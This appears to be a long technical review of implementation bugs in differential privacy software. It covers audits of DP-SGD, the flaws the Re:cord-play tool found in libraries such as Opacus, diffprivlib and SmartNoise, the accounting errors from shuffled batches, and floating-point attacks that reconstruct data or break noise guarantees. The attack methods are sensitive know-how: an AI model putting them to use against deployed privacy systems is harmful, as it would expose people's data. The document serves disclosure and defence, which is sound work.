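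The figure of 2.79 is a lower bound that depends on how good the attack is, so the true ε could be anywhere between 2.79 and the 17,000 or so that the theorem supports. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading a weak lower bound can be. They tested a version of DP-SGD that clips the average of the gradients instead of each gradient, which removes the limit on any one example's influence. A conventional audit gave a lower bound on ε of less than 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. A second audit used f-DP, which describes the whole tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections instead of a single ε and δ, and showed clearly that the program was completely broken.

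Audits with access to the internals of the training process also detect more. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* reports that, with such access, its audit found strong batch-size violations at every claimed ε tested, whereas an earlier method caught them only when the claimed ε was small.

### A cheaper check, and the authors' response

Nobody needed to train 1,000 models to catch this bug. If one example can change a batch gradient g by at most s, then |B| examples together can make it at most |B| times as long:

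‖g‖ ≤ |B| · s.

With the code's value s = C₁C₂/|B|, the limit for the MNIST settings is 0.01, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the code's gradients exceeded it. With the correct s = C₁C₂, the limit rises to about 41 and the check passes. Passing doesn't prove that s is right, since the inequality is only a necessary condition, but a program can test the inequality at every training step with almost no extra computation.

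Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar bugs. One was in research code from 2018, and its authors fixed it before the paper passed peer review. The other was in TensorFlow Privacy, a Google library. Tramèr had reported it in 2020, and it was still unresolved in early 2022. To make such errors easier to spot, he and his colleagues recommended that papers describe algorithms as closely to the code as possible and write out operations on individual examples. Stevens and colleagues described their algorithm as computing one gradient for the whole batch, so a reader cannot see where the averaging takes place.

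Stevens and colleagues accepted the analysis and began to increase the noise to match their theorem. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the correct amount of noise makes the models significantly less accurate. They praised Stevens and colleagues for publishing code that faithfully reproduced the paper's experiments, since the error would have been much harder to trace without it. The published theorem is true, so a machine-checked proof would have caught the error only if it covered the code, including the loss function's division by |B|.

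### Record and replay

Privacy audits become impractical for programs with many steps. The more complicated the output, the more runs an auditor needs, and a positive result doesn't show where the error is. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of errors, but developers usually have to rewrite the program in a special language. Joseph Near and David Darais helped create one such language, Duet, but they and their colleagues wrote backpropagation clipping in PyTorch, an ordinary machine learning library.

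In their study of 12 open-source libraries, Cebere and colleagues observed that most private programs alternate between ordinary code and calls to a few basic noise mechanisms, such as the Laplace mechanism. If the mechanisms are correct, the program is private as long as it meets two conditions. First, changing one record must change the input to each mechanism by no more than the declared sensitivity. Second, everything else, including the choice of mechanism and the amount of noise, may depend on the private data only through results that are already noisy.

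Their tool, Re:cord-play, checks both conditions by running the program twice:

- On a dataset D, it logs every call to a noise mechanism, with the input, the declared sensitivity, the other settings, the output and the state of the random number generator.
- On a dataset D′ that differs in one record, it returns the logged output at each call instead of drawing new noise.
- It then compares the two logs.

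Reusing the old outputs is essential because the first mechanism would otherwise return different values in the two runs, and all later steps could differ for that harmless reason. With the outputs and random numbers held fixed, any remaining difference must come from the data.

The tool can catch the error in NIST's doubled-count example with just two runs. *Research post*, a blog post by Erb and Fitzsimons about the study they helped write, works through this case. On a dataset of three records, the input to the Laplace mechanism is 6 and the output happens to be 6.8. On a dataset of four records, the input is 8, and the tool returns 6.8 again. The inputs differ by 2 but the declared sensitivity is 1, so the tool reports an error at that call.

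If the auditor does not trust a mechanism, a second version of the tool runs it many times on its two logged inputs and estimates the privacy loss from the outputs. This takes far fewer samples than auditing the whole program, because a single mechanism's output is usually simple.

### Wrong sensitivity and missing noise

Several of the bugs were one-word mistakes. In SmartNoise, a toolkit from Microsoft and the OpenDP project, one function computes a private covariance matrix, which describes how the columns of a table vary together. The function clips extreme values to an allowed range and saves the clipped copy as "newdata". It then computes the covariance from "data", the original table. The declared sensitivity is correct for the clipped copy, but a single outlier in the original can change the result by any amount.

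IBM's diffprivlib had an error in its linear regression code, which adds noise in proportion to sensitivity. For one part of the calculation, the sensitivity is the square of the largest absolute value that a feature can take. The code should have compared the feature's lower and upper bounds to find that value, but it used the lower bound twice. For a feature between 0 and 100, it computed a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000 and so added no noise to that part of the calculation.

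The bug in Private-PGM, a library for synthetic data, seems to have appeared when developers moved the JAM algorithm from its original research code. JAM scores each candidate statistic by the difference between two error measures. Replacing one person's record can shift each measure by up to 2, possibly in opposite directions, so the score's sensitivity is 4. The proof was correct and the original code used 4, but the version in Private-PGM used a smaller value.

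Noise can also disappear when the sensitivity is right. Synthcity, another synthetic data library, includes PrivBayes, an algorithm that models each column of a table as depending on a few "parent" columns. Its code sets the noise scale to

2 · (number of features − K)/(number of records · ε),

where K is the number of parents. With 10 features, 1,000 records, K = 3 and ε = 1, the scale is 0.014. If K equals the number of features, the scale is 0 and the program releases exact values. This bug appears only at certain settings, so a test that used K = 3 would have missed it.

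### Spending the same budget twice

MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine prepares each numeric column before training. One step estimates the column's range, and another finds values common enough to keep. Each step is differentially private on its own and uses the full ε. Some columns, such as those with few distinct values, go through both steps, but the engine mistakenly counts ε only once. The actual privacy loss for those columns is 2ε, twice the reported amount.

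An accounting bug in SmartNoise SQL, the toolkit's database interface, makes it overstate privacy loss. Its "odometer" tracks how much privacy a series of queries has used up. One of the odometer's formulas should contain ln(1/δ) under a square root, but the code leaves out the logarithm. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ln(1/δ) is about 11.5 and 1/δ is 100,000, so the affected term is about 93 times too large. The odometer therefore always falls back on cruder formulas and reports a higher ε than necessary. The reported bound is still true, but users might stop querying too early or think their data has less protection than it does.

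The count of 13 privacy violations in the abstract by Cebere and colleagues should therefore be treated with some caution. The results table has 12 entries, including the SmartNoise SQL bug. Two MOSTLY AI errors share an entry, and counting them separately may explain the total of 13.

### Private data in places assumed to be public

The remaining bugs leaked data even though the sensitivity and the noise scale were correct. They occurred where a program used private data to choose its own settings.

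The clearest example is in Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD. Two datasets can "differ in one record" because one has an extra record (add-or-remove) or because they have the same size but one record is different (replace-one). The number of records is public under replace-one. The sampling method in Opacus assumes add-or-remove, where the number is private because it reveals whether someone is in the dataset.

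Opacus divides the noisy gradient by the expected batch size, which it calculates from the exact number of records. With 1,000 records in ten batches, the expected size is 100. With 999, it is 99.9, which the code rounds down to 99. One person's presence can therefore change the size of every update, and the privacy accounting does not include this. Cebere and colleagues consider it a violation for small datasets and note that the privacy loss shrinks as the dataset grows. This fault is much milder than the missing noise in Synthcity, though each counts as one violation in the total.

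The same confusion affects simpler functions in diffprivlib. Damien Desfontaines, who also co-wrote the study, points out in *Don't use diffprivlib* that the library's mean function divides by the true number of records, which is only valid in the replace-one version. Its histogram function adds only enough noise for the add-or-remove version. The documentation did not specify which version applied.

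Other programs used private data to decide what to do next:

- Synthcity's PrivBayes privately selects a set of parent columns, but then looks up the exact score of that set and uses it to decide whether to keep it.
- MOSTLY AI's engine checks the raw data to decide whether to call a private mechanism, so anyone who can see which mechanisms ran learns something about the data.
- The logistic regression in diffprivlib takes its list of possible classes from the data. If only one person belongs to a rare class, the list reveals whether that person is present.
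- dpmm, a library for synthetic data, sets the range of each column from the largest value in the data unless the user supplies a range.

Some privacy libraries also mishandled NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer stores for an undefined result. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a clipping rule such as "if the value is above 100, replace it with 100" leaves NaN unchanged. The NaN can then spread through the calculation to the output, where added noise cannot hide it. Cebere and colleagues tested six libraries with NaN and infinite values, and only Google's handled them correctly throughout.

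Desfontaines found that a single NaN in the input made diffprivlib's median function return NaN. The same function returned an answer for a dataset of one zero and 2,982 ones, but crashed every time the dataset contained one more 1. Both failures leak data because they can reveal whether one person's record is in the dataset.

### Where the tool found nothing

Cebere and colleagues found no violations in OpenDP, JAX Privacy, PipelineDP or Google's differential privacy library, but they tested only parts of some of these. They tested a clustering algorithm in Google's library and two algorithms for synthetic data in OpenDP. Their preprint also listed TensorFlow Privacy among the libraries with no violations, but the published version leaves it out.

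Passing Re:cord-play's tests is weak evidence that a program has no privacy bugs, because the tool tests particular pairs of datasets and can miss a bug that appears only with unusual data or a rare random event. A developer also has to mark by hand the variables that should not depend on private data, and may overlook one. The tool must control the program's random numbers, so it doesn't work with some hardware generators and is difficult to use on large distributed systems. The study covered only programs that run locally in Python.

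The reported bugs are not a complete list, even for the libraries with violations, because Cebere and colleagues stopped testing each implementation at the first bug. But a reported bug is strong evidence of a coding error. For a wrong sensitivity, the log contains two inputs that are further apart than the program declared, which anyone can check. For a setting that depends on private data, the log records the dependence but not how much an outsider could learn from it. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that such a dependence could in theory have no effect on the output.

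They recommend building private programs from frameworks such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which offer a limited set of vetted operations and track sensitivity automatically. This would have made many of the mistakes much less likely, but existing code would have to be rewritten. Closed software has such problems too, though it is harder for outsiders to inspect. *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* (Chourasia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports implementation bugs and misconfigurations in Apple's system.

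### Whether maintainers fixed the bugs

There is little public information on fixes for these bugs. Cebere and colleagues reported the bugs to the libraries' maintainers, gave them 60 days before publication, and promised to add details of the fixes to the paper. The published version still contains that promise, but the details haven't been added.

SmartNoise's maintainers had earlier fixed a different privacy bug, in a function that estimates the range of the data, according to OpenDP's *Releases* page for the toolkit. In response to Desfontaines's criticism, diffprivlib's maintainers said they had never intended the library for production use, and they changed its introductory page to make this clearer. They did not mention the regression bug in their reply.

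Erb and Fitzsimons wrote that the maintainers of several audited libraries had agreed to run the new tests automatically as part of development. But the Opacus bug was still unpatched, although Cebere had reported a similar problem to the Opacus maintainers in 2022.

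## Privacy computed for one sampling method while training used another

A training program can clip correctly, add the intended noise and still report the wrong ε if its privacy accounting assumes a different way of choosing batches. Most DP-SGD code shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches, while the reported ε usually comes from a theorem about batches drawn independently at random. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, a 2026 paper at the NDSS security conference, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues measured an ε of at least 12.7 at settings for which a published paper had reported 3.

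### Why random batches reduce the privacy cost

An attacker who doesn't know which training steps used a person's record has a harder time finding traces of it. Suppose that one step is ε₀-differentially private for the examples in its batch, and that each example joins the batch with probability q. For some outcome, let P₁ be its probability when a given example is in the batch and P₀ its probability when the example is not. The overall probability is then

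(1 − q) · P₀ + q · P₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) · P₀.

With ε₀ = 1 and q = 1%, one person's record can raise the probability of an outcome by at most 1.7%, compared with 172% without sampling. Sampling lowers the step's ε from 1 to about 0.017. DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which needs a more complicated formula, but the benefit still comes from sampling. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by subsampling.

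The argument uses P₀ as the probability of the outcome on a dataset without the example. That is correct only if the rest of the batch has the same distribution whether or not the batch includes the example. Poisson sampling meets this condition because it selects each example for each batch independently. Batch sizes therefore vary, and an example may appear in several batches or in none.

With shuffling, the program puts the examples in random order and cuts the list into batches of equal size, so each example appears exactly once per epoch (one pass through the data). An example that joins a batch takes the place of another. Developers prefer shuffling because picking random examples from a dataset too large for memory is slow, and because much machine learning software and hardware works best with fixed-size batches, which Google's TPU chips require.

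### How fixed batches reveal an example's position

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed comparison in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* They replaced gradients with single numbers between −1 and 1. In their example, every record is −1 except one, which is +1 in dataset D and a blank worth 0 in dataset D′. The blank keeps the number of records the same, so both datasets can be split into equal batches.

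With four batches of three records, the batch totals before noise might be −3, −1, −3, −3 on D and −3, −2, −3, −3 on D′. Shuffling changes which batch has the different total, but the other totals are always −3, so the different one is easy to spot if the noise is low. Under Poisson sampling, the number of −1s in each batch is random and independent of where the special record went, so the other records don't reveal its position.

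Their formulas show how large the difference is for 10,000 batches of b records, one epoch, and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.4. For Poisson sampling, standard accounting gives ε = 4 with δ of about 0.000012. Under shuffling, the probability that at least one noisy total is 2.2 or more above −b is about 31% on D and 0.15% on D′. A guarantee with ε = 4 would allow at most e⁴ × 0.15%, or about 8%, on D. By choosing the best cutoff, Chua and colleagues showed that shuffling needs a δ of at least 0.226 at ε = 4, which is far too large to offer any real protection.

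At σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Processing the data in a fixed order gives an ε of about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling. The ratio is still large, but both values would count as strong privacy.

Shuffling sometimes gives stronger privacy than Poisson sampling. Chua and colleagues proved that, for any noise level and more than one batch, shuffling needs a smaller δ once ε is large enough. A likely reason is that Poisson sampling can pick the same example many times in one epoch. Developers therefore can't treat the Poisson figure as a safe overestimate or correct it by a constant factor.

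The 2024 comparison covered only one epoch. The same group extended it to several epochs in *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) and again found large gaps, even when the program reshuffled the data before every epoch. Both papers give lower bounds on the privacy loss of shuffling. The group conjectured, but did not prove, that its example is the worst case for one epoch.

### The audit of shuffled DP-SGD

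Annamalai and colleagues ran a privacy audit, with δ fixed at 10⁻⁵, to test whether the gap appears at settings used in practice.

Earlier audits of DP-SGD mostly used a model's loss or individual gradients. With shuffling, the attacker must consider every batch the chosen record might be in. For each possible batch, Annamalai and colleagues calculated how likely the observed outputs would be with the record present and with a blank in its place. They averaged each likelihood over the batches, took the ratio of the two averages, and multiplied the ratios from all epochs. In general, this calculation must cover every possible ordering of the data, but in the example by Chua and colleagues all other records are identical, so only the chosen record's position matters.

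They first applied this test to a simplified algorithm that adds up numbers and noise without training a model. With 100 batches, one epoch and a billion simulated runs, the measured ε was 8.96 at σ = 0.5, 4.01 at σ = 1 and 1.44 at σ = 1.5, whereas Poisson accounting gives 6.49, 0.73 and 0.30. The measurements matched the lower bounds that Chua and colleagues had calculated, which is good evidence that the test works.

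They then simulated 101 combinations of noise, batches and epochs from two well-known papers, one by De and colleagues on image classifiers and one by Li and colleagues on language models. About two-thirds of the combinations had a substantial gap. The table lists the largest gap for each dataset.

| Dataset | σ | Batches per epoch | Epochs | Reported ε | Measured ε (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
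| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The headline finding, that the privacy of published models had been overstated by up to four times, comes from this table. Annamalai and colleagues' conference slides note that they simulated training under the worst-case threat model, in which the attacker controls every gradient. They did not attack the published models. The figures therefore refute the claim that shuffled DP-SGD guarantees these values of ε, but they don't measure how much the published models leak about real people.

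**Tests on trained networks.** Annamalai and colleagues also trained small networks for one epoch on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, and on two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and FMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. They cut each dataset to 10,000 records and set the noise to give a chosen ε under Poisson accounting. All their attackers could see the noisy update at every step, but they differed in which gradients they could set:

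- The "target-canary" attacker sets only the gradient of the chosen record.
- The "partially informed" attacker also sets the last gradient in each of the other batches, pointing it in the opposite direction.
- The "worst-case" attacker controls all gradients.

With batches of 100 on FMNIST, the partially informed attacker measured ε values of 3.46, 4.66 and 5.78, against claimed values of 1, 2 and 4. The results on Purchase-100 were nearly the same. This attacker changes almost none of the training data, so the violation does not depend on ruining the model.

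Such violations take many runs to detect. On CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 1, a thousand trained models were too few to refute the guarantee, but ten thousand were enough. Annamalai and colleagues chose the best decision threshold on the same runs they used for the estimate, a common practice in audits that makes the stated 95% confidence somewhat too high. This could matter for a narrow gap such as 6.24 against 6.39, but hardly for 3 against 12.73.

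### Where the gap was small

The target-canary attacker never measured an ε above the claimed one, so an auditor who used only this attacker would have found no problem. In this attack, the other batches have no opposing gradients to distinguish them from the batch that contains the chosen record.

With batches of 1,000, the partially informed attacker found only small gaps, and only in some settings. Larger batches mean fewer steps, which also narrowed the gap in the simplified algorithm at low noise. But Annamalai and colleagues suspect that the gaps are small partly because their test is weak, since the ordinary gradients in a large batch disturb the likelihood calculation. They expect that about a billion runs might reveal larger gaps. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence that large batches make shuffling safe.

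The measured ε also differed little from the claimed ε at strong privacy settings. On Purchase-100 with batches of 100, the measured ε was 0.09 for a claimed 0.1, but between 1.6 and 1.8 for a claimed 0.4.

### Incomplete shuffling

To save memory, some programs shuffle records only within a buffer of, say, 1,000 at a time instead of shuffling the whole dataset. With batches of 100, a record from the first 1,000 can only land in the first ten batches, so an attacker has fewer batches to search. Other programs cut the data into batches and then shuffle the order of the batches, so the same records always stay together. If a record's neighbors in the file differ from the rest of the data, an attacker can use them to identify its batch.

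Annamalai and colleagues tested both variants on Purchase-100:

| Claimed ε | Full shuffling | Buffer of 1,000 | Batches cut before shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 to 0.31 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.61 to 1.80 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

Only the worst-case attacker could detect the second variant. The researchers searched public code on GitHub and found about 10,800 files that shuffled before batching and 290 that batched first. These projects were for ordinary, non-private training, where the order is not a privacy bug. The danger is that developers often build private training on existing data-loading code.

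### Better sampling and accounting since 2024

The simplest remedy is to use the sampling method that the theorem assumes. Opacus already offered Poisson sampling, though with a separate bug involving the dataset size, but its version works well only when the program can read any record quickly. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues generated Poisson batches for large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. They set a maximum batch size, filled smaller batches with blanks and dropped random examples from larger ones. On 46 million advertising records from the company Criteo, private models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling and the same noise.

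The maximum size also creates a privacy problem, because removing one example from a full batch lets another take its place, which can change the sum by two clipped gradients instead of one. Chua and colleagues chose a limit that batches would almost never reach and added the small chance of exceeding it to δ. A 2025 analysis by Arun Ganesh counts the doubled sensitivity only where a batch could overflow. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) avoids the doubling by adding a random number of blank examples to each batch before cutting it to size. In its tests with the best noise distribution, hiding the batch sizes this way raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equaled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is roughly 100 blanks for batches of about 10,000.

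Another option is random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, which independently assigns each example to a random batch. As with shuffling, each example is used exactly once per epoch, but the batch sizes vary, so the other examples' batches don't reveal an example's own. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) finds that random allocation gives slightly better privacy than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings, and makes accurate privacy accounting for it much faster.

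Developers who switch to random allocation but keep their Poisson accounting could repeat the original mistake. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) shows that Poisson accounting remains valid for some calculations based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Poisson accounting is not valid in general when it combines the full distribution of the privacy loss over many steps, even though random allocation is often more private than Poisson sampling.

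There is still no tight upper bound on the privacy loss of ordinary shuffling. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) derived simple formulas for random allocation and showed that their proof does not carry over to shuffling. With two batches and σ = 1, the example by Chua and colleagues produces output distributions that are further apart, by a standard measure, than the pair that bounds random allocation (1.59 against 0.86). The conjecture that this example is the worst case for shuffling remains open.

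### False or only unproven

Many researchers, beginning with Abadi and colleagues, were open about the mismatch. TensorFlow Privacy's function for computing ε includes a reminder of the Poisson sampling assumption, and De and colleagues stated that they shuffled but reported ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Li and colleagues did not mention shuffling, which Annamalai and colleagues inferred from the Li team's code. Before 2024, treating the Poisson figure as an approximation was understandable, since nobody had shown how far off it could be. But readers who are told of the mismatch learn only that ε may be wrong, not by how much.

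The reported ε is false as a guarantee for shuffled DP-SGD if a calculation or an audit at the same settings gives a lower bound above it. This is the case for the MNLI settings, where the lower bound is 12.73 and the reported ε is 3. The guarantee is supposed to cover any gradients within the clipping limit, so the result holds even though a real language model may never produce the gradients used in the simulation. A claim restricted to realistic gradients would need its own proof.

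The theorem doesn't cover the training run, so it doesn't prove the reported ε, but the figure has been shown to be too low only if a lower bound exceeds it. In the range where shuffling provably leaks less than Poisson sampling, the figure is correct, though the usual proof doesn't justify it.

Developers who shuffle can use the guarantee proven for a fixed order, since shuffling is never less private. For the MNLI settings, that guarantee is an ε of about 87 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is too weak to be useful in practice. The true ε for shuffling therefore lies somewhere between 12.7 and 87.

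A machine-checked proof would have exposed the mismatch only if it covered the code that builds the batches. The proof would then have failed at the step that assumes each example is picked independently.

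## Rounding errors in differential privacy software

A program can use the right sensitivity formula, noise scale and sampling method and still leak data through rounding. A computer can generate only some of the noise values that the privacy proof allows, so the last digits of an output can reveal the true answer. Rounding can also make a computed sum change by far more than the exact sum when one record changes, so noise scaled to the exact sum's sensitivity is too small.

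### Gaps in the noise

*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the standard code for the Laplace mechanism is not private. Mironov compares the problem to a program that adds only even numbers to a count. Anyone who knows the count is either 100 or 101 can tell which by checking whether the output is even, however large the noise is. Floating-point noise has a similar flaw in its last digits.

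The standard code draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes

noise = ±λ · ln(U),

where λ is the noise scale. In the proof, the result can be any real number. On a computer, U is usually a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, and both the logarithm and the multiplication round their results. Some doubles (64-bit floating-point numbers) therefore come up too often and others never come up. Adding the true answer moves these gaps, and they end up in different places for different answers. With λ = 3, Mironov found that the output 1.5 + 2 · 2⁻⁵² could come from a true answer of 1 but not 0, while 1.5 + 3 · 2⁻⁵² could come from 0 but not 1.

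An output like this rules out one of the two datasets with certainty. For true answers of 0 and 1, the chance of getting such an output was at least 35% at every noise scale Mironov tried up to 3, and close to 100% at the smallest scales. Even with far more noise (λ = 1,000,000), a single output ruled out one of the true answers 100 and 101 nearly 40% of the time. The two should have been almost impossible to tell apart, because ε should be 10⁻⁶ at that scale.

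Since each query appeared to cost almost no privacy, an attacker could ask a great many. Mironov reconstructed a database of 18,000 records from PINQ, an early system for private queries, with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total ε below 10⁻⁶. Three other general-purpose systems of the time, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT, relied on the same method of generating noise. (Airavat's released code had only a placeholder for the noise, so Mironov tested the library that its developers had used in their experiments.)

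### Repairs that did not work

Mironov also explained why two simple repairs fail. The first is to round the noise before adding it, for example to a multiple of 2⁻³². If the two possible true answers differ by only 2⁻³³, they then have no outputs in common, so every output reveals which answer is true. The second is to generate noise without gaps. This fails because the addition also rounds its result, and how coarsely it rounds depends on the true answer.

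A decimal computer that keeps three significant digits would have the same problem. If the true answer is 0 and the noise is 0.0457, the output is 0.0457. If the true answer is 1, that output would require noise of −0.9543, which has too many digits. The nearest available noise values give 0.046 and 0.045. Every output from a true answer of 1 is a multiple of 0.001, so the true answer cannot be 1 if the output has a fourth decimal place.

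Three open-source libraries had adopted fixes that did not solve this problem. IBM's diffprivlib combined several random samples to make the noise harder to reconstruct, while SmartNoise Core and OpenDP used high-precision arithmetic to generate noise without gaps. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) showed that all three leaked information. In double precision, every output from a true answer of 1 is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. When the true answer is 0, the output is the noise itself, which can fall between these multiples if it is smaller than 0.5. For a count with ε = 1, about 25% of outputs reveal the true answer this way. Haney and colleagues presented these attacks as a new class, but Mironov had made essentially the same argument against gap-free noise ten years earlier.

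The problem also affected mechanisms other than Laplace. In *Tiny bits matter*, Desfontaines lists eight affected mechanisms in diffprivlib and three each in SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, including Gaussian noise in all three libraries. Haney and colleagues also found leaks in the private quantile functions of diffprivlib and SmartNoise Core. Those functions choose an interval privately and then return a random number from it, and the number's precision depends on where the interval starts.

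The maintainers of all three libraries acknowledged the reports in late 2021. In SmartNoise Core and OpenDP, users had to switch on the floating-point features, and the documentation warned that this might be dangerous, so neither library came with a guarantee that they were safe. A machine-checked proof would have revealed the error only if it modeled floating-point addition, because the Laplace mechanism is private in real arithmetic.

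### Gaussian noise and running time

Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, extended Mironov's attack to Gaussian noise from NumPy, PyTorch and Go, and tested it on DP-SGD in Opacus. Given a noisy gradient, they tried to tell whether it came from a batch of images of a single digit or from the same batch with one image replaced by a zero. They were right up to 92.56% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did better when the noise was larger. They did no better than guessing when the replacement resembled the rest of the batch. They also found that two implementations of discrete noise, a common repair for floating-point gaps, leaked information through timing because larger noise values took longer to generate. From the output and running time of a private sum, they picked the right dataset 69.15% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65% at higher values. These last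 figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because choosing the dataset whose true sum is closer to the output, without any timing, would succeed about 69.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10, and differential privacy allows this.

### Sums that change too much

Even perfect noise does not protect a sum if the program underestimates the sum's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it. Differential privacy software usually clips each value to a range from L to U before adding the values. In exact arithmetic, replacing one record can then change the sum by at most U − L, and adding or removing one can change it by at most the larger of |L| and |U|. Libraries use these formulas to set the noise, but computers round the running total, so the actual change can be larger.

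Mironov had described the danger in a 2012 paper, using a sum of about a billion numbers. Increasing the first number by 1 changed the computed total by 129. The example did not refute any library's guarantee, because the numbers had such a wide range that the standard formula already gave a sensitivity above a billion. This part of the paper went mostly unnoticed until Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found examples in which the formula gives too low a sensitivity.

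One of these examples needs only 17 numbers. In the full version of their paper, Casacuberta and colleagues set L slightly above 0.5 and U to the next double, so the two differ by 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. Call this difference u. If one record is replaced, the real-number sum can change by at most u. The computer's sum changes by 16u:

- The first 16 numbers all equal L. Their total is slightly above 8, and the computer stores it exactly. The doubles between 8 and 16 are 16u apart.
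- If the last number is also L, the new total falls exactly halfway between two doubles. The standard rule for ties rounds it down here.
- If the last number is U, the new total is just above the halfway point, so the computer rounds it up to the next double.

A program that sets its noise for a sensitivity of u therefore guarantees no better than 16ε. At a claimed ε of 0.5, the true value is at least 8, so one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000 instead of 1.6. The error grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Mironov had suggested Kahan summation, which keeps rounding errors from building up, but it does not help here because a single rounding at the end causes the whole difference.

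Adding or removing a record can also have too large an effect, but this takes many roundings in the same direction. For n numbers with k binary digits after the leading one, Casacuberta and colleagues constructed datasets in which the true sensitivity is

1 + n²/2^(k+3)

times the value from the formula. Doubles have k = 52, so a dataset of about a billion numbers gives a factor of 33. Lower precision makes the problem much worse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format used in machine learning, k is 7, and 64 numbers are enough for a factor of 5.

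The order of the records can matter even more, although it should not affect their sum. Suppose a program adds about 16.8 million ones and 8.4 million twos in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. If it adds the ones first, it gets the correct total of 33,554,432. If it adds the twos first, the total stays at 16,777,216 once it gets there, because adding 1 gives a number halfway between two representable values, which rounds back down.

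Integer addition avoids rounding errors, but it can overflow. When a sum of 64-bit unsigned integers exceeds the largest value the format can hold, it normally wraps around to 0, so one record can change the total by nearly 2⁶⁴.

### Affected libraries and their responses

Casacuberta and colleagues tested these failures on several libraries. In all but 3 of 20,000 runs of one experiment at ε = 0.5, they correctly identified which of two datasets the program had used. If the guarantee had held, their success rate would have been limited to about 62%.

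| Library | Overflow | One rounding | Repeated rounding | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM diffprivlib | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google's library | no attack reported | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenDP and SmartNoise | no attack reported | yes | yes | yes |
| Chorus (private SQL queries) | no attack reported | yes | yes | yes |
| PINQ | no attack reported | no attack reported | in principle | yes |

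The repeated-rounding attack on PINQ needed about 270 million records, and the test ran out of memory. Opacus and Airavat also set their noise using the real-number formula, so Casacuberta and colleagues considered them vulnerable too but did not report attacks on either.

Casacuberta and colleagues sent their paper to the maintainers and waited 30 days before publishing it. All the maintainers indicated that they were working on the problem, and Google's bug-reporting program gave the researchers an honorable mention. Only OpenDP had warned its users about this kind of arithmetic error. The researchers were members of the OpenDP team and discovered the problem while writing proofs for the library's code. A machine-checked proof would also have exposed it, if the proof modeled the computer's addition rather than addition on real numbers.

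### What an attacker would need

The attacks on noise require outputs at full precision, because they use digits that are lost when a statistic is rounded to two decimal places. The attacker must also know how the software generates noise, which is easy to find out for open-source libraries, and have a short list of possible true answers, which is easy to make for a count. Few real attackers would meet all of these conditions, but these are fair conditions for testing the guarantee, because differential privacy is supposed to protect people even from an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset.

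The attacks on sums depend on data that would hardly ever occur naturally, but an attacker could create it in a system that lets users supply their own function to transform each record before the sum. Casacuberta and colleagues therefore considered the threat most immediate for interactive query systems, and less so for statistics that an agency publishes once. Recent SQL systems such as Chorus do not accept such functions, although an attack based on a single rounding might still work if the records are sorted by the sensitive value. The researchers also suspected that a user-defined loss function could expose DP-SGD to the same problem, but did not test this.

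Jin and colleagues assumed a central server that sees each noisy gradient and knows both candidate batches. That assumption is realistic only for some forms of federated learning, in which users train a shared model without pooling their data. Someone who sees only the finished model has much less information. The timing attack needs measurements accurate to millionths of a second and does not work well when a program draws many noise values at once, as DP-SGD does.

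None of these papers reports an attack on a live service or a leak of real people's data from one. Mironov's reconstruction through PINQ comes closest to a practical attack, since it used only ordinary counting queries. The other experiments provide strong evidence that the guarantees were false, but little evidence of how often anyone could have exploited the flaws.

### Repairs and what they cost

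**Rounding before release.** Mironov's own repair, the snapping mechanism, rounds the answer after adding the noise. It limits the true answer to a range from −B to B, adds Laplace noise, rounds the result to a multiple of the smallest power of 2 that is at least λ, and applies the limit again. For a query with sensitivity 1, Mironov proved that the floating-point version satisfies differential privacy with

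ε = 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹ · B/λ.

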